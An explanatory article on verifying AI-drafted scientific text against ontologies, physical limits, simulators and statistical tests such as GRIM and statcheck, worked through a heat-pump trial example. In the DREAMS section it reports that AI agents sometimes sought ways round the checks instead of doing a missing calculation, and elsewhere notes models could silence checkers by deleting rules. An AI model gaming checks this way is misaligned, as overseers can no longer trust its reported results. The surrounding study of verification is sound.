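Pasting the ontology into the prompt is simpler, but the model may not follow it. Babaei Giglou and colleagues tried this with the Pizza Ontology and 51 questions, and scored each answer by how close its meaning was to that of a reference answer. The average score rose from 45.7% to 60.3% for their largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, but fell from 39.7% to 34.7% for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. These are old models, and similarity is a weak measure of correctness.

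Llama-3.3-70B scored 55.2% with the ontology in one notation and 39.7% with the same ontology in another. A reasoner would derive the same consequences from both. Pasting the ontology into the prompt may improve a draft, but the model can still break its rules, so the output still needs a check.

### Real terms, allowed relations and true statements

An ontology can support three different checks on a claim, and passing one of them doesn't imply passing the next.

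| Claim | Do the terms exist? | Is the relation allowed? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 3 has a cryothermal inductor | No | Can't be checked | Can't be checked |
| The subsidy rated its comfort as 6 | Yes | No, only households give ratings | No |
| House 3 rated its comfort as 6 | Yes | Yes | Depends on the questionnaire |

Ontologies are most useful for the first two checks. They can show whether a claim is true if it follows from their rules or conflicts with them, as sentence 3 does, but most trial findings do neither.

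If the ontology has the rule "whatever gives a comfort rating is a household", an OWL reasoner given the claim about the subsidy concludes that the subsidy is a household. It finds a contradiction only if another rule makes subsidies and households disjoint. Lean, by contrast, would reject the equivalent expression, c(subsidy), as badly formed. A checker that uses OWL therefore needs either the disjointness rule or a separate test of which relations are allowed.

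Tesseract Academy's *Foundational Research*, an undated study on the consultancy's own website, tested nine models on the first two checks. The models had to write 30 known links between genes and diseases in a formal notation. A program looked up each term in Biolink, a vocabulary for biomedical data, and counted any term it didn't find as invented. It also checked that the output contained a gene, a disease and a permitted relation between them.

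Seven models produced well-structured output every time, but two of them, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, failed every task and invented 49 and 65 terms respectively. Claude Sonnet invented none but passed only 73% of the tasks, because some of its outputs did not label any disease as a disease. The two checks are worth reporting separately because checking terms against a list of real ones would not have revealed Sonnet's errors.

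In a further test, models had to supply terms from the Gene Ontology, which has 48,329 terms, each with a seven-digit number. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had passed all 30 of the original tasks, made up numbers and failed every task that asked for the term for a named process. Seven digits allow ten million combinations, so a random number has about a 0.5% chance of being in use, and a lookup would catch nearly all made-up numbers. The few that got through would almost certainly refer to the wrong process.

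Tesseract Academy describes a pass as "correctness", which overstates what the program checks. By the Academy's own description, the program would accept a link between a real gene and the wrong disease if that type of link is permitted.

Real terms used in the wrong place may be a more common error than invented terms. *Large language models as medical code selectors* compared 33 models on choosing codes from a standard classification used in primary care. Most invented almost no codes, perhaps because the prompt included search results. But only 10 of the 33 scored above 0.85 on F1, a measure that falls when a model chooses wrong codes or misses right ones. Most models' errors were therefore mainly omissions and real codes that didn't fit, and a lookup would catch neither. The models also rarely declined to choose, and sometimes supplied a code for an unintelligible phrase.

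### An ontology of the paper itself

The classes in an ontology can also represent parts of an argument. *Logic-Ontological Reconstruction of Scientific Discourse* (Bedratyuk, 2025) uses classes such as hypothesis, method, result and conclusion, with rules for how they should connect. For example, a method should validate a hypothesis, and a result should justify a conclusion. A GPT agent labels the passages of a paper, links them and checks whether the links follow the rules.

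In 40 artificial texts with planted defects, such as a missing method, the system found 79% of the defects, and 82% of its reports were correct. In 40 papers from journals that major databases had dropped, the figures were 66% and 74%. Bedratyuk describes the reports on 40 articles from leading journals as mostly false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the stated precision of 71%.

The labelling figures are also hard to interpret. The agent found 37% of the expected conclusions in the artificial texts. Bedratyuk presents the other 63% as missing from the texts, but the agent may have overlooked some of them.

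Whether a paper passes depends heavily on how the agent labels the links. Bedratyuk presents two papers with the same parts and the same number of links. One passes because its links are labelled "validates" and "justified by", while the other fails because the agent chose weaker labels such as "mentions" and "leads to". An independent reasoner cannot correct a wrong label, because the agent has already made that judgement before the reasoner runs.

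This system should detect that the heat-pump draft has no hypothesis. It might well pass sentence 6, where the word "so" connects a result to a conclusion. Whether that result is good enough to support a causal conclusion depends on statistics and study design.

### Ontologies written by language models

Small fields may have no suitable ontology, and experts need time to write one. Fathallah and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, Mistral-large, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2) each write ontologies for wine, chemical information, environmental microbiology and sewer networks. They then ran a syntax checker, the reasoners HermiT and Pellet, and the OOPS! scanner on the ontologies. When a tool found a problem, the model proposed a repair, for up to 25 rounds.

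Before these checks, 7 of the 16 ontologies were inconsistent and 14 had at least one flaw that OOPS! rates as critical. Afterwards, none had either problem. The count of inconsistent ontologies is uncertain because 14 of the drafts had syntax errors, which can prevent a reasoner from reading a file properly.

The perfect final score is less impressive than it looks because the repairs continued until the tools stopped reporting problems. The model could also repair an ontology by deleting a rule. For example, deleting the rule that separates heat pumps from combustion heaters would resolve the contradiction with sentence 3, but the checker could then no longer detect the error. Fathallah and colleagues don't report how many repairs were deletions.

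A consistent ontology can still be badly wrong. GPT-4o's wine ontology passed the reasoners' consistency checks before and after the repairs, but it had 80 relations between things and declared 72 relations symmetric. A symmetric relation holds in both directions, as "is next to" does. If "has maker" were symmetric, every winery would have its own wines as makers. The expert-written wine ontology used for comparison has one symmetric relation.

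AI-written ontologies can also have too few classes and levels to resolve many claims. The expert ontology for environmental microbiology has 8,892 classes and 27 levels, while the largest AI-written one had 342 classes and none had more than three levels. The models were given only a short description, some keywords and a few examples. Newer models would probably do better.

Even a better model could put the mistake from sentence 3 into the ontology as a subclass rule, and the reasoner would then find the draft consistent with the ontology. An expert should therefore read the rules before anyone uses them to check a draft. For the heaters in this trial, the expert would read a handful of short statements, including the one about gas.

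## Simulations and physical limits

Sentence 4 of the draft reads, "At −3 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the pumps delivered 14 units of heat per unit of electricity." The sentence uses real terms and breaks no rule of logic, but a few lines of arithmetic show that no heat pump can deliver that much heat per unit of electricity at those temperatures. Such checks take so little work that it makes sense to try them before running a simulator, a program that computes what a model of a system predicts for given inputs.

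### Units, balances and bounds

The simplest check is on units. At these temperatures, the house in the first section loses 4,600 watts, which over a day is 4.6 kW × 24 h, or about 110 kilowatt-hours. If a draft gave the daily loss as "110 kilowatts", a program could reject it without any information about houses, because a daily loss is an amount of energy and kilowatts measure a rate. The same program would accept "11 kilowatt-hours", which has the right units but is a tenth of the correct value.

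Unit errors may be only a small share of all errors. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models on 520 problems about the physics of solids and liquids, and used GPT-4o to sort most of the wrong answers by type of error. Fewer than 2% were unit errors. Misused concepts were far more common, making up 66.5% of GPT-4o's own errors. The models tested are now old, and some misused units may have been counted in a separate category for inconsistent notation.

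The next check uses conservation of energy. A heat pump takes an amount of heat Q_c from outside, uses an amount of electricity W, and delivers the sum indoors:

Q_h = Q_c + W

If a draft reported 3,600 W from the air, 500 W of electricity and 4,600 W of heat delivered, the pump's output would exceed its input by 500 W. This check needs all three figures, but sentence 4 gives only the ratio of heat to electricity. If a pump delivered 14 units of heat for each unit of electricity, the energy would still balance as long as the other 13 units came from the air.

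The second law of thermodynamics supplies the missing constraint. When heat Q enters or leaves something at absolute temperature T, it carries entropy Q/T, and total entropy can't fall. The house must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the outdoor air loses, so Q_h/T_h ≥ Q_c/T_c. Replacing Q_c with Q_h − W and rearranging gives an upper limit on the ratio in sentence 4:

Q_h / W ≤ T_h / (T_h − T_c) = 293.15 / (293.15 − 270.15) ≈ 12.7

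The claim of 14 is above the limit, so it contradicts the model.

The temperatures in this calculation must be in kelvins. In degrees Celsius, the formula gives 20/23, or about 0.87, and the checker would reject even correct figures for working heat pumps. The limit also assumes that the pumps take their heat from the outdoor air. A pump that takes it from the ground at 8 °C has a limit of 293.15/12, or about 24.4, and could in principle reach 14. The checker therefore needs the type of pump from the trial records and should return "unresolved" if it is missing.

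If these are air-source pumps, the number may come from a mix-up of units. The researcher's notes may have given heat in megajoules and electricity in kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so 14 megajoules of heat per kilowatt-hour of electricity is a ratio of 3.9, which is ordinary for a heat pump. The author would still have to confirm this in the notes.

### A possible number that may still be wrong

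If sentence 4 had claimed a ratio of 9, it would pass. Only a model of real equipment could dispute it.

Such a model would include, for example, how the heat gets into the room. A pump that feeds radiators has to heat water well above room temperature. With water at 45 °C, the limit falls to 318.15/48, or about 6.6, so a claimed ratio of 9 is impossible. With underfloor heating at 30 °C, the limit is about 9.2, so 9 would require a nearly perfect machine. A simulator of a particular pump would also include losses in the compressor and fan, and predict an even lower ratio.

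Each added detail makes the check stronger but adds an assumption that may not hold in these 28 homes. The thermodynamic limit applies to every air-source pump at these temperatures, while a simulator of one pump with radiators at 45 °C applies only to homes with that pump and radiator temperature.

### How SimulRAG uses a simulator

*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses simulators to correct a language model's answers to scientific questions. The model first answers each question five times without the simulator. It then splits each answer into separate claims and merges the duplicates.

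The system next estimates how confident to be in each claim. It draws a graph with a point for every answer and every claim, and links each answer to the claims it supports. The distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path between them. If all the points are connected, the confidence in claim c is:

conf(c) = (number of points − 1) / (sum of distances from c to all other points)

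For example, suppose five answers contain three claims between them. Claim A appears in all five, claim B in the first two, and claim C only in the third. The graph has eight points. The distances to the other seven points add up to 9 for A, 17 for B and 19 for C. The confidence is therefore 7/9 = 0.78 for A, 7/17 = 0.41 for B and 7/19 = 0.37 for C.

GPT-4o then reads the simulator's handbook and decides whether the simulator could test each claim, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. A claim goes to the simulator if it meets both conditions:

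conf(c) < 0.4 and bound(c) = 1

In the example, only claim C could qualify. This saves work, but it assumes that a claim repeated across answers is probably right. If the researcher's notes mixed up megajoules and kilowatt-hours, all five drafts of the heat-pump paragraph would probably contain the ratio of 14. That ratio would have the highest confidence, so the system would never test it.

To run the simulator, GPT-4o reads the question and the handbook and fills in the inputs. A program rejects unknown field names and values outside the permitted range, and GPT-4o tries again. There were 30 rejections in 600 test calls, mostly because of wrong field names. A template turns the simulator's output into sentences, and a language model compares each selected claim with them. If the claim agrees with the output, its confidence becomes 1. If it conflicts, the model rewrites it and its confidence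 also becomes 1. If the output neither supports nor contradicts the claim, its confidence stays the same.

Finally, the system discards every claim with a confidence below 0.4 and writes an answer from the rest, so uncertain claims that the simulator doesn't cover are lost. This is reasonable for answering questions, but in a research paper it could remove a true finding that appeared in only one draft. A list of unresolved claims would be more useful to an author.

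Xu and colleagues tested SimulRAG on 1,000 questions about climate, 1,000 about influenza and 200 about city traffic. The climate and influenza simulators were emulators, which are fast approximations trained on the output of larger models. The language models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in some of the traffic tests. The simpler methods used for comparison either gave the language model the simulator's output before it wrote an answer or had it revise the whole answer afterwards. On average, SimulRAG's answers contained 30.4% more distinct true claims than those of the best simpler method, and the proportion of claims that were true was 16.3% higher.

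Checking 45% of the claims raised the combined score for accuracy and completeness by 14.1 points, and checking the rest added only 2.2.

A separate test compared SimulRAG with an agent that ran the simulator before writing anything. On climate questions with GPT-4o, 97% of the agent's claims were true, compared with 85% of SimulRAG's, but the agent's answers contained half as many true claims. An author who wants few errors might still prefer the agent's shorter answers. On influenza questions, SimulRAG gave more true claims and a higher share of its claims were true, at 90% compared with 76% for the agent.

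### What "true" means in these tests

The reference answers in these tests came from the same simulators, so for any claim a simulator covers, "factuality" means agreement with the simulator. Xu and colleagues also instructed the language model to assume that the simulator's output was "100% correct and accurate".

Some of the reference answers look doubtful. One gives the average temperature of Suresnes, a suburb of Paris, as 7.9 °C in 2050 under a warming scenario, although the Paris area already averages about 12 °C. A language model would lose marks for answering 13 °C, which is more plausible. In the traffic examples, one city cuts demand by 31% and another has a concert that raises it by 22%. Both give traffic priority at a main junction, and vehicle idling time falls by exactly 93.1% in both. An identical result under such different conditions needs an explanation.

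The comparison between methods is still meaningful because all of them had the same simulators. The gains show that SimulRAG is good at making answers agree with a simulator, but this improves a research text only if the simulator is accurate for the case.

The simulator also has to cover the claim. GPT-4o excluded 34.5% of the climate claims, 41% of the influenza claims and 50.4% of the traffic claims as untestable, and human reviewers agreed with most of these exclusions. The simulators therefore covered only about half to two-thirds of the claims, even though the questions were written around them. They would cover much less of an ordinary research paper.

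Mistakes about what a simulator covers are not equally harmful. Wrongly excluding a claim leaves it unchecked, while wrongly including one may lead the language model to "correct" a true sentence using output about something else. Some claims can be excluded without a language model. If a heat-pump simulator is valid between −10 °C and 15 °C, a fixed program can exclude a claim about −20 °C. Deciding whether a simulator that computes room temperature can test a claim about comfort takes more judgement.

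### Simulations that solve the wrong problem

SimulRAG relies on finished simulators that take a few inputs. A new problem requires an input file that describes the whole simulation, and AI agents increasingly write these files. Such a file may run without errors but describe a different problem from the one intended.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, looked for such errors in files for MOOSE, an open-source platform that simulates heat, fluid flow, the deformation of materials and other processes. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equations one by one, so a program can read the equations back from the file without running it. For example, the temperature T in a wall that contains a heating cable follows this equation:

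c ∂T/∂t − ∂/∂x (k ∂T/∂x) − q = 0

The first term is the heat the wall stores, the second is the heat it conducts, and the third is the heat from the cable. Each term has its own entry in the file, as do the boundary conditions, such as 20 °C on the inner surface and −3 °C on the outer one. If the entry for the cable is missing, MOOSE solves the equation without q and still produces a smooth, believable temperature curve.

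Song and colleagues' verifier uses a table that matches 130 types of entry to mathematical terms. It reads the file and lists every term, with its coefficient and the region where it applies, along with the boundary conditions and the starting state. It also simplifies the list, for example by combining two conduction terms with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 into one with a coefficient of 0.8. It then compares the result, item by item, with a list for the intended problem.

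The verifier makes each comparison without a language model and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million. If a file contains an entry that the table doesn't cover, the verifier never reports the whole file as satisfied.

Song and colleagues built MooseBench to measure how often AI-written files are wrong. It contains 220 simulation requests in ordinary engineering language, each with an input file written by an expert. The table shows results for five of the models they tested. The first three wrote the file directly from the request, while the last two also wrote a specification of the problem.

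| Model | Files that ran, out of 220 | Ran but had a confirmed error | Ran and satisfied every check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The remaining files that ran had no confirmed errors but at least one unresolved item. The test for whether a file ran was lenient, since a file could pass by showing no error within two seconds. But even among files from the first three models that ran to completion, 39% to 56% were wrong. The most common errors were in coefficients and boundary conditions.

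Song and colleagues ran the OpenAI models with reasoning turned off and took one attempt per request, so GPT-6 Sol's high error rate doesn't show the best that current models can do. The rate also depends heavily on the model. GPT-6.1 Terra had less than half of GPT-6 Sol's error rate under the same conditions, but still only about a third of its 220 files ran and satisfied every check.

Song and colleagues solved the files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with those from the expert files. Of 63 files with a confirmed error, 56 gave a solution that was off by more than 1%, and the typical error was about as large as the solution. Of 48 files that satisfied every check, 6 were off by more than 1%. Two of those were off by about 100%, although their equations were right. Like the expert files, they divided space into pieces too large to capture a thin layer where the solution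 changes quickly, so neither set of results was reliable. The verifier doesn't check for this kind of numerical error.

### Testing the checker

People can write the same problem in many ways, so a checker that only compared files would often raise false alarms. Song and colleagues tested the verifier on 962 harmless rewrites of the expert files, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term in two. The verifier's verdict never changed, while a direct comparison of the entries in the files flagged 742 of the rewrites as errors.

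They also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term or doubling a coefficient. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286, left 9 unresolved, and could not reconstruct an equation in the other 18.

To confirm that the changes were correctly classed as harmless or harmful, they ran a sample in MOOSE. All 77 files with harmless rewrites gave the same solution as before. Of 80 harmful changes that allowed a comparison, 75 altered the solution. The other five may still be real errors. For example, doubling the conductivity of a plain wall doubles the heat that escapes but leaves the steady temperatures unchanged, because they still fall evenly from 20 °C to −3 °C across the wall. A check of the equations would find this error, which a comparison of temperatures alone would miss.

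The verifier uses the same table to read both the expert file and the AI-written one, so if the table gave the wrong term for an entry, the error would appear in both lists and they would still match. The runs in MOOSE give some protection against this. The verifier can also raise false alarms. It flagged one file that had turned a problem about a stretched bar into an equivalent problem about diffusion, because the table doesn't include that equivalence. The expert files also contained errors, and Song and colleagues had to correct 38 terms in 34 of them.

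### Repairs that follow a wrong specification

A list of errors should help a language model fix its input file, but a new problem has no expert file to compare with. So in the repair experiment, each of seven models read the request and wrote its own specification before writing an input file. Song and colleagues then gave each model one attempt to repair that file with each of three kinds of feedback: an instruction to check its own work, the log from running MOOSE, or the verifier's report on where the file differed from the model's specification. They scored the repaired files against the expert versions on a scale from 0 to 1.

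Compared with self-checking, the verifier's report raised the average score by 0.024 for both GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B. It lowered the score by 0.037 for GPT-5.4, 0.018 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.048 for GPT-6 Luna. For the other two models, the difference was within the margin of error.

The verifier's report did harm when the model's specification was wrong. Suppose a request gives an outdoor temperature of −3 °C, and the model writes 3 °C in its specification but the correct −3 °C in the input file. The verifier reports the mismatch, and the model changes the correct value to 3 °C. In 28 of the 35 cases where the report made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse, the model had removed a reported mismatch and introduced new errors. Running the files would not have exposed the problem, because slightly more of them ran after repairs based on the report than after self-checking.

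To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the specifications of these three models in stages and repeated the repairs. The table shows how much higher or lower the average score was with the verifier's report than with self-checking.

| Model | Own specification | One-third of errors corrected | Two-thirds corrected | All correctable errors corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.038 |
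| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.025 | +0.041 | +0.047 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | −0.021 | −0.001 | +0.012 |

Both kinds of repair used the same corrected specification, so the verifier's advantage doesn't come from better information. With a correct specification, a fixed program found the differences better than the model that wrote the file. The gains were modest, though. With a fully corrected specification, GPT-5.4's average score was 0.826 after self-checking and 0.864 with the verifier's report.

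A specification that is good on average can still do damage. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications of the seven models, yet the report made its files worse because a few errors in the specifications spoiled correct work. The same could happen to a research text if, for example, a language model revised it to agree with the ontology that wrongly ruled out gas-fired heat pumps.

### Checking the run and the explanation

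A simulation can go wrong even when its equations are right, and its results can be misinterpreted in a draft. Several systems check these later stages.

*Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysVEC, which reproduces figures from published physics papers. Once a script runs, PhysVEC compares it with an expert's description of the problem. It then runs the script on cases with known answers, such as very small systems that another method can solve exactly. A similar test for a house simulator would set the indoor and outdoor temperatures equal and check that no heat is lost. Finally, PhysVEC increases the numerical precision until the result stops changing.

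In one task, about electrons in a trap, comparing the script with the expert's description revealed that it had the wrong trap depth and omitted a rescaling step. PhysVEC corrected both, and its figure closely matched the published one. But Deng and colleagues ran these physics tests on only 5 of their 100 tasks, because they required so much computation. The rival systems also lacked the experts' descriptions and test cases, so PhysVEC's better results may be due as much to that expert knowledge as to the checking.

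*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs calculations in density functional theory, a method for predicting the properties of materials from the behaviour of their electrons. A program confirms that each number an AI agent uses matches the recorded output it came from. Language models then judge whether the settings suit the calculation. The agents sometimes looked for a way round these checks instead of doing a missing calculation.

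A version without the checks reached a nearly correct answer even though only 81% of its essential steps had succeeded, so a good result is weak evidence that the calculation was sound. With the checks, every essential step passed, but the system needed about 13 times as much input text. Some of the extra work only confirmed settings that were already fine. In one study, a judge rejected the final report because the agents had never tested how much empty space the simulation needed around a metal surface. The agents then ran the test and found that the original value was adequate.

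The answer passed all these checks but was still physically wrong. The problem in that study was to find where a carbon monoxide molecule binds most strongly to a platinum surface. DREAMS put it in a hollow between atoms, as earlier calculations of the same type had done, but in experiments it sits on top of an atom. Wang and colleagues state that their checks do not establish that a result is physically correct.

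Explanations need a different test. A draft might explain sentence 7, "Electricity use fell by 12% in the second winter", by adding that the second winter was milder. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) tests explanations of simulated results by changing the supposed cause and rerunning the simulator. The effect of a cause is the average result with one setting minus the average with the other.

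Suppose the outdoor temperature averaged 5 °C in the first winter and 6.8 °C in the second, with 20 °C indoors in both. The house that loses 200 watts per degree would need 3,000 W of heat in the first winter and 2,640 W in the second. If the pump is equally efficient in both winters, its electricity use falls by 12%. Rerunning the simulation of the second winter at 5 °C removes the fall, so the milder weather explains all of it in the simulation.

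Their system, MechSim, also checks that each explanation follows a chain of causes that exists in the simulator and agrees with published evidence. Language models scored its explanations against those of three other methods, and MechSim's scored highest in 31 of 36 comparisons. Those scores are weaker evidence than the re-runs because they again depend on language models assessing text. The re-runs can show only what drives a result inside the simulator. In the trial itself, the 12% could also have come from new insulation or from families who spent January abroad.

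## Statistical and econometric models

Sentence 4 of the heat-pump draft contradicts a law of physics. Sentences 5 and 6 contain numbers that can't be right, and a program can find both errors from the text alone. Sentence 6 also makes a causal claim, which is harder to check because it depends on facts the draft leaves out.

### An average that no ratings can produce

Sentence 5 reads, "Comfort, rated by all 28 households in whole numbers from 1 to 7, averaged 5.19." Whole-number ratings have a whole-number total, so the average must be a whole number divided by 28. Only two totals come close:

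145 / 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible. For an average M of N whole numbers, printed to two decimal places, the test looks for a whole number between N × (M − 0.005) and N × (M + 0.005). If a sentence reports an average of 5.19 for whole-number answers from 28 households, the total would have to lie between 145.18 and 145.46. There is no whole number in that range, so the sentence is false whatever the households answered.

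The test gets weaker as the sample grows. With 28 households, only 28 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so a random wrong average has a 72% chance of failing. With 90 households the chance is 10%, and with 100 or more it is zero. Rounding to fewer decimal places also weakens the test. If the draft had given the average as 5.2, it would have passed, because any average with one decimal place passes when there are ten or more households.

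False alarms come from wrong assumptions about the ratings. If one household left the question blank, a total of 140 from 27 households gives 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. If each household answered three comfort questions, there are 84 ratings, and 436/84 also rounds to 5.19. The words "all 28" rule out a blank answer, but they could be the mistake rather than the average. A checker also has to allow for different rounding rules, since 5.125 may be reported as 5.12 or 5.13.

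Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, a paper about a system for grading published studies, mention a related test called GRIMMER, which applies the same idea to standard deviations. Suppose the author corrects the average to 5.18 and adds a standard deviation (SD) of 0.76. The squares of the ratings must also add up to a whole number, and with a total of 145 their sum is:

27 × SD² + 145² / 28

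An SD between 0.755 and 0.765 puts the sum of the squared ratings between 766.28 and 766.69. No whole number falls in that range, so an SD of 0.76 is impossible. An SD of 0.75 would allow a sum of 766, but the sum must be odd because the ratings have an odd total, and a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. An SD of 0.77 allows a sum of 767, so it passes.

### Recomputing a p-value

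Sentence 6 reads, "It was higher in homes offered the subsidy, t(26) = 2.20, p = .01, so the subsidy raised comfort." The t-value is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. The 26 is the degrees of freedom, which for this test is the number of households minus two, so it matches the 28 households in sentence 1. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. For these numbers it is .037 if differences in either direction count and .018 if only one direction counts, and neither value rounds to .01.

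A free program called statcheck automates this calculation. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes its four steps. The program converts an article to plain text, finds results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the printed one. A mismatch counts as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if it moves the result across .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sentence 6 has an ordinary inconsistency, because .01 and .037 are both below .05.

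That label can understate the error's seriousness. The draft also reports on electricity use, and if the researcher tested both outcomes, a common adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, would halve the significance threshold to .025. The result would then be significant with the printed p-value of .01 but not with the recomputed .037. Statcheck also cannot determine which number is wrong. The author may have miscopied t rather than p, since a t-value of 2.78 would give p = .01, and only the original output can show which.

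To allow for rounding, statcheck accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The p-value for 2.0 is .055, but 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, for which p is just below .05. It also accepts a one-sided p-value if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article. If the draft had p = .02 and mentioned the pumps' directional vents, statcheck would accept the wrong p-value.

Corrections for multiple tests cause false alarms in statcheck. With three outcomes, the Bonferroni correction multiplies a p-value of .037 by three, and statcheck would flag the correct figure of .11 as a gross inconsistency. The program also misses many results. In 49 articles, it read 67.5% of the results that people had found by hand. Most of those it missed were in tables or had an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. Some critics reject the tool altogether, and *statcheck is flawed by design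 and no valid spell checker* (2024) blames its design.

Human authors made many of these errors before language models could draft a paper. Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 psychology articles from 1985 to 2013 and found results it could read in 16,695 of them. About half of those had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. The rates per p-value were lower, at 9.7% and 1.4% according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*, because articles contain many results. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant. This may be because authors recheck disappointing numbers more carefully than welcome ones, but the data don't show the cause.

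### Statistical checks on AI-written papers

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes GRIM and statcheck as tests of whether reported numbers are internally coherent. Both work on a finished draft and, as Nguyen and Bagci (2026) point out in *PaperAnchor*, recompute a statistic only from the numbers printed beside it. A writer with a calculator can easily make invented numbers pass these tests. If a language model invents t(26) = 2.20 and computes p = .037 from it, statcheck will accept the result.

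Newer systems apply statistical rules while an AI agent is still writing. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 agents that turns a research repository into a paper. Code rejects any comparison that an agent has marked as significant unless its p-value is below .05. Two people audited five finished papers by hand, two from this system and three from a single agent. The numbers were almost always right, but both systems made overbroad claims, naming a wider class of methods than the study had tested. Nguyen and Bagci then had the system list what each study had not tested. On the same papers, it then caught four of the five overbroad sentences, up from three.

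Selective reporting is another problem that recomputing a p-value can't reveal. If an agent tests 20 independent outcomes and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one gives p < .05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that carries out whole studies. If a draft reports two or more p-values, the system requires it to give the number of tests run and a correction for that number. Code also rejects a main finding whose p-values are all .05 or higher, unless the conclusion is that there is no effect or too little evidence. Two-thirds of all rejections concerned the choice of results, typically because a draft treated a non-significant analysis as a finding. In 36 runs, only one rejection was for a number that didn't come from real output.

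Some tools that offer to check arithmetic use a language model instead of calculating. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) lists checks on whether percentages add up to 100, whether sample sizes agree and whether the study design supports causal language. It runs all of these checks with a small language model, Qwen3 8B, so any result may be wrong. If a program had the right numbers, it could add up the percentages exactly.

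Extracting the right numbers from a paper can be difficult. When Vowels and Cummins had their language-model agents extract results from trial reports, the agents matched experts' labels for 21 of 22 p-values, but only 19 of 30 confidence intervals and 10 of 16 percentages. Many of the passages contained several numbers, which explains some of the mismatches. A language model could extend statcheck to tables and unusual formats, but any misread number could cause a false alarm, so a reviewer should see the original passage next to the verdict.

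Statistical patterns can also raise suspicion without proving anything. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained a classifier to recognize papers with fabricated tables. Genuine tables more often had consistent differences between neighbouring values. Given a fabricated paper and a genuine one, the classifier scored the fabricated paper higher about 99% of the time for papers by GPT-4o, and 88% of the time for papers by GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training. A high score is a good reason to ask for the data. A failed GRIM test is stronger evidence, because it proves that the average, the number of ratings or the description of the scale is wrong.

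### Why a difference may not be an effect

Correcting the p-value to .037 leaves the second half of sentence 6, "so the subsidy raised comfort", still to be checked. A causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, helps show what this conclusion requires.

In the trial's diagram, an arrow from the offer to comfort represents the effect claimed in the draft. Another arrow runs from income to the offer, because richer households may have been more likely to hear about the subsidy and apply. A third runs from income to comfort, because richer households can afford better insulation. Income therefore links the offer to comfort by a second route, so comfort could differ between the groups even if the offer had no effect.

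A simple equation shows how large the error can be:

comfort = a + (T × offer) + (B × income) + other influences

The offer is 1 for households that had it and 0 for the rest. T is the true effect of the offer, B is the effect of income, and *a* is a constant. If the other influences average out to zero in each group, the two averages are:

With the offer: a + T + B × (average income with the offer)

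Without it: a + B × (average income without the offer)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the omitted-variable formula:

naive estimate = T + B × (income difference between the groups)

Suppose the offer raises comfort by 0.2 points and each extra £10,000 of annual income raises it by 0.5 points. Households with the offer earn £8,000 more on average, which adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points to their comfort. The naive estimate, which ignores income, is therefore 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 points, three times the true effect.

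The bias can also go the other way. *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2026) describes a programme in which administrators favour poorer households, or take bribes and favour richer ones. If households with the offer earned £8,000 less than the others, the estimate would be 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the subsidy would appear to lower comfort.

### What the data can and cannot identify

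The same difference of 0.6 would appear if the subsidy raised comfort by 0.6 and income had no effect on comfort. The averages in the draft can't distinguish these two cases. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes identification problems as those that persist however large the sample is. A trial with 28,000 households would measure the 0.6 more precisely but would not bring it closer to 0.2.

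The causal claim is therefore consistent with the graph but doesn't follow from it. It would follow, apart from chance differences, if officials had assigned the offers by lottery, because a lottery removes the arrow from income to the offer. The draft doesn't mention a lottery. A causal model can show that the conclusion needs an assumption of this kind, but not that a lottery took place.

If the researcher recorded incomes, the analysis can correct for them by subtracting 0.5 × 0.8 from the naive estimate. The graph also shows that the analysis should not control for heat pumps. The subsidy affects comfort mainly by getting households to fit a pump, so comparing only households with pumps would remove most of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

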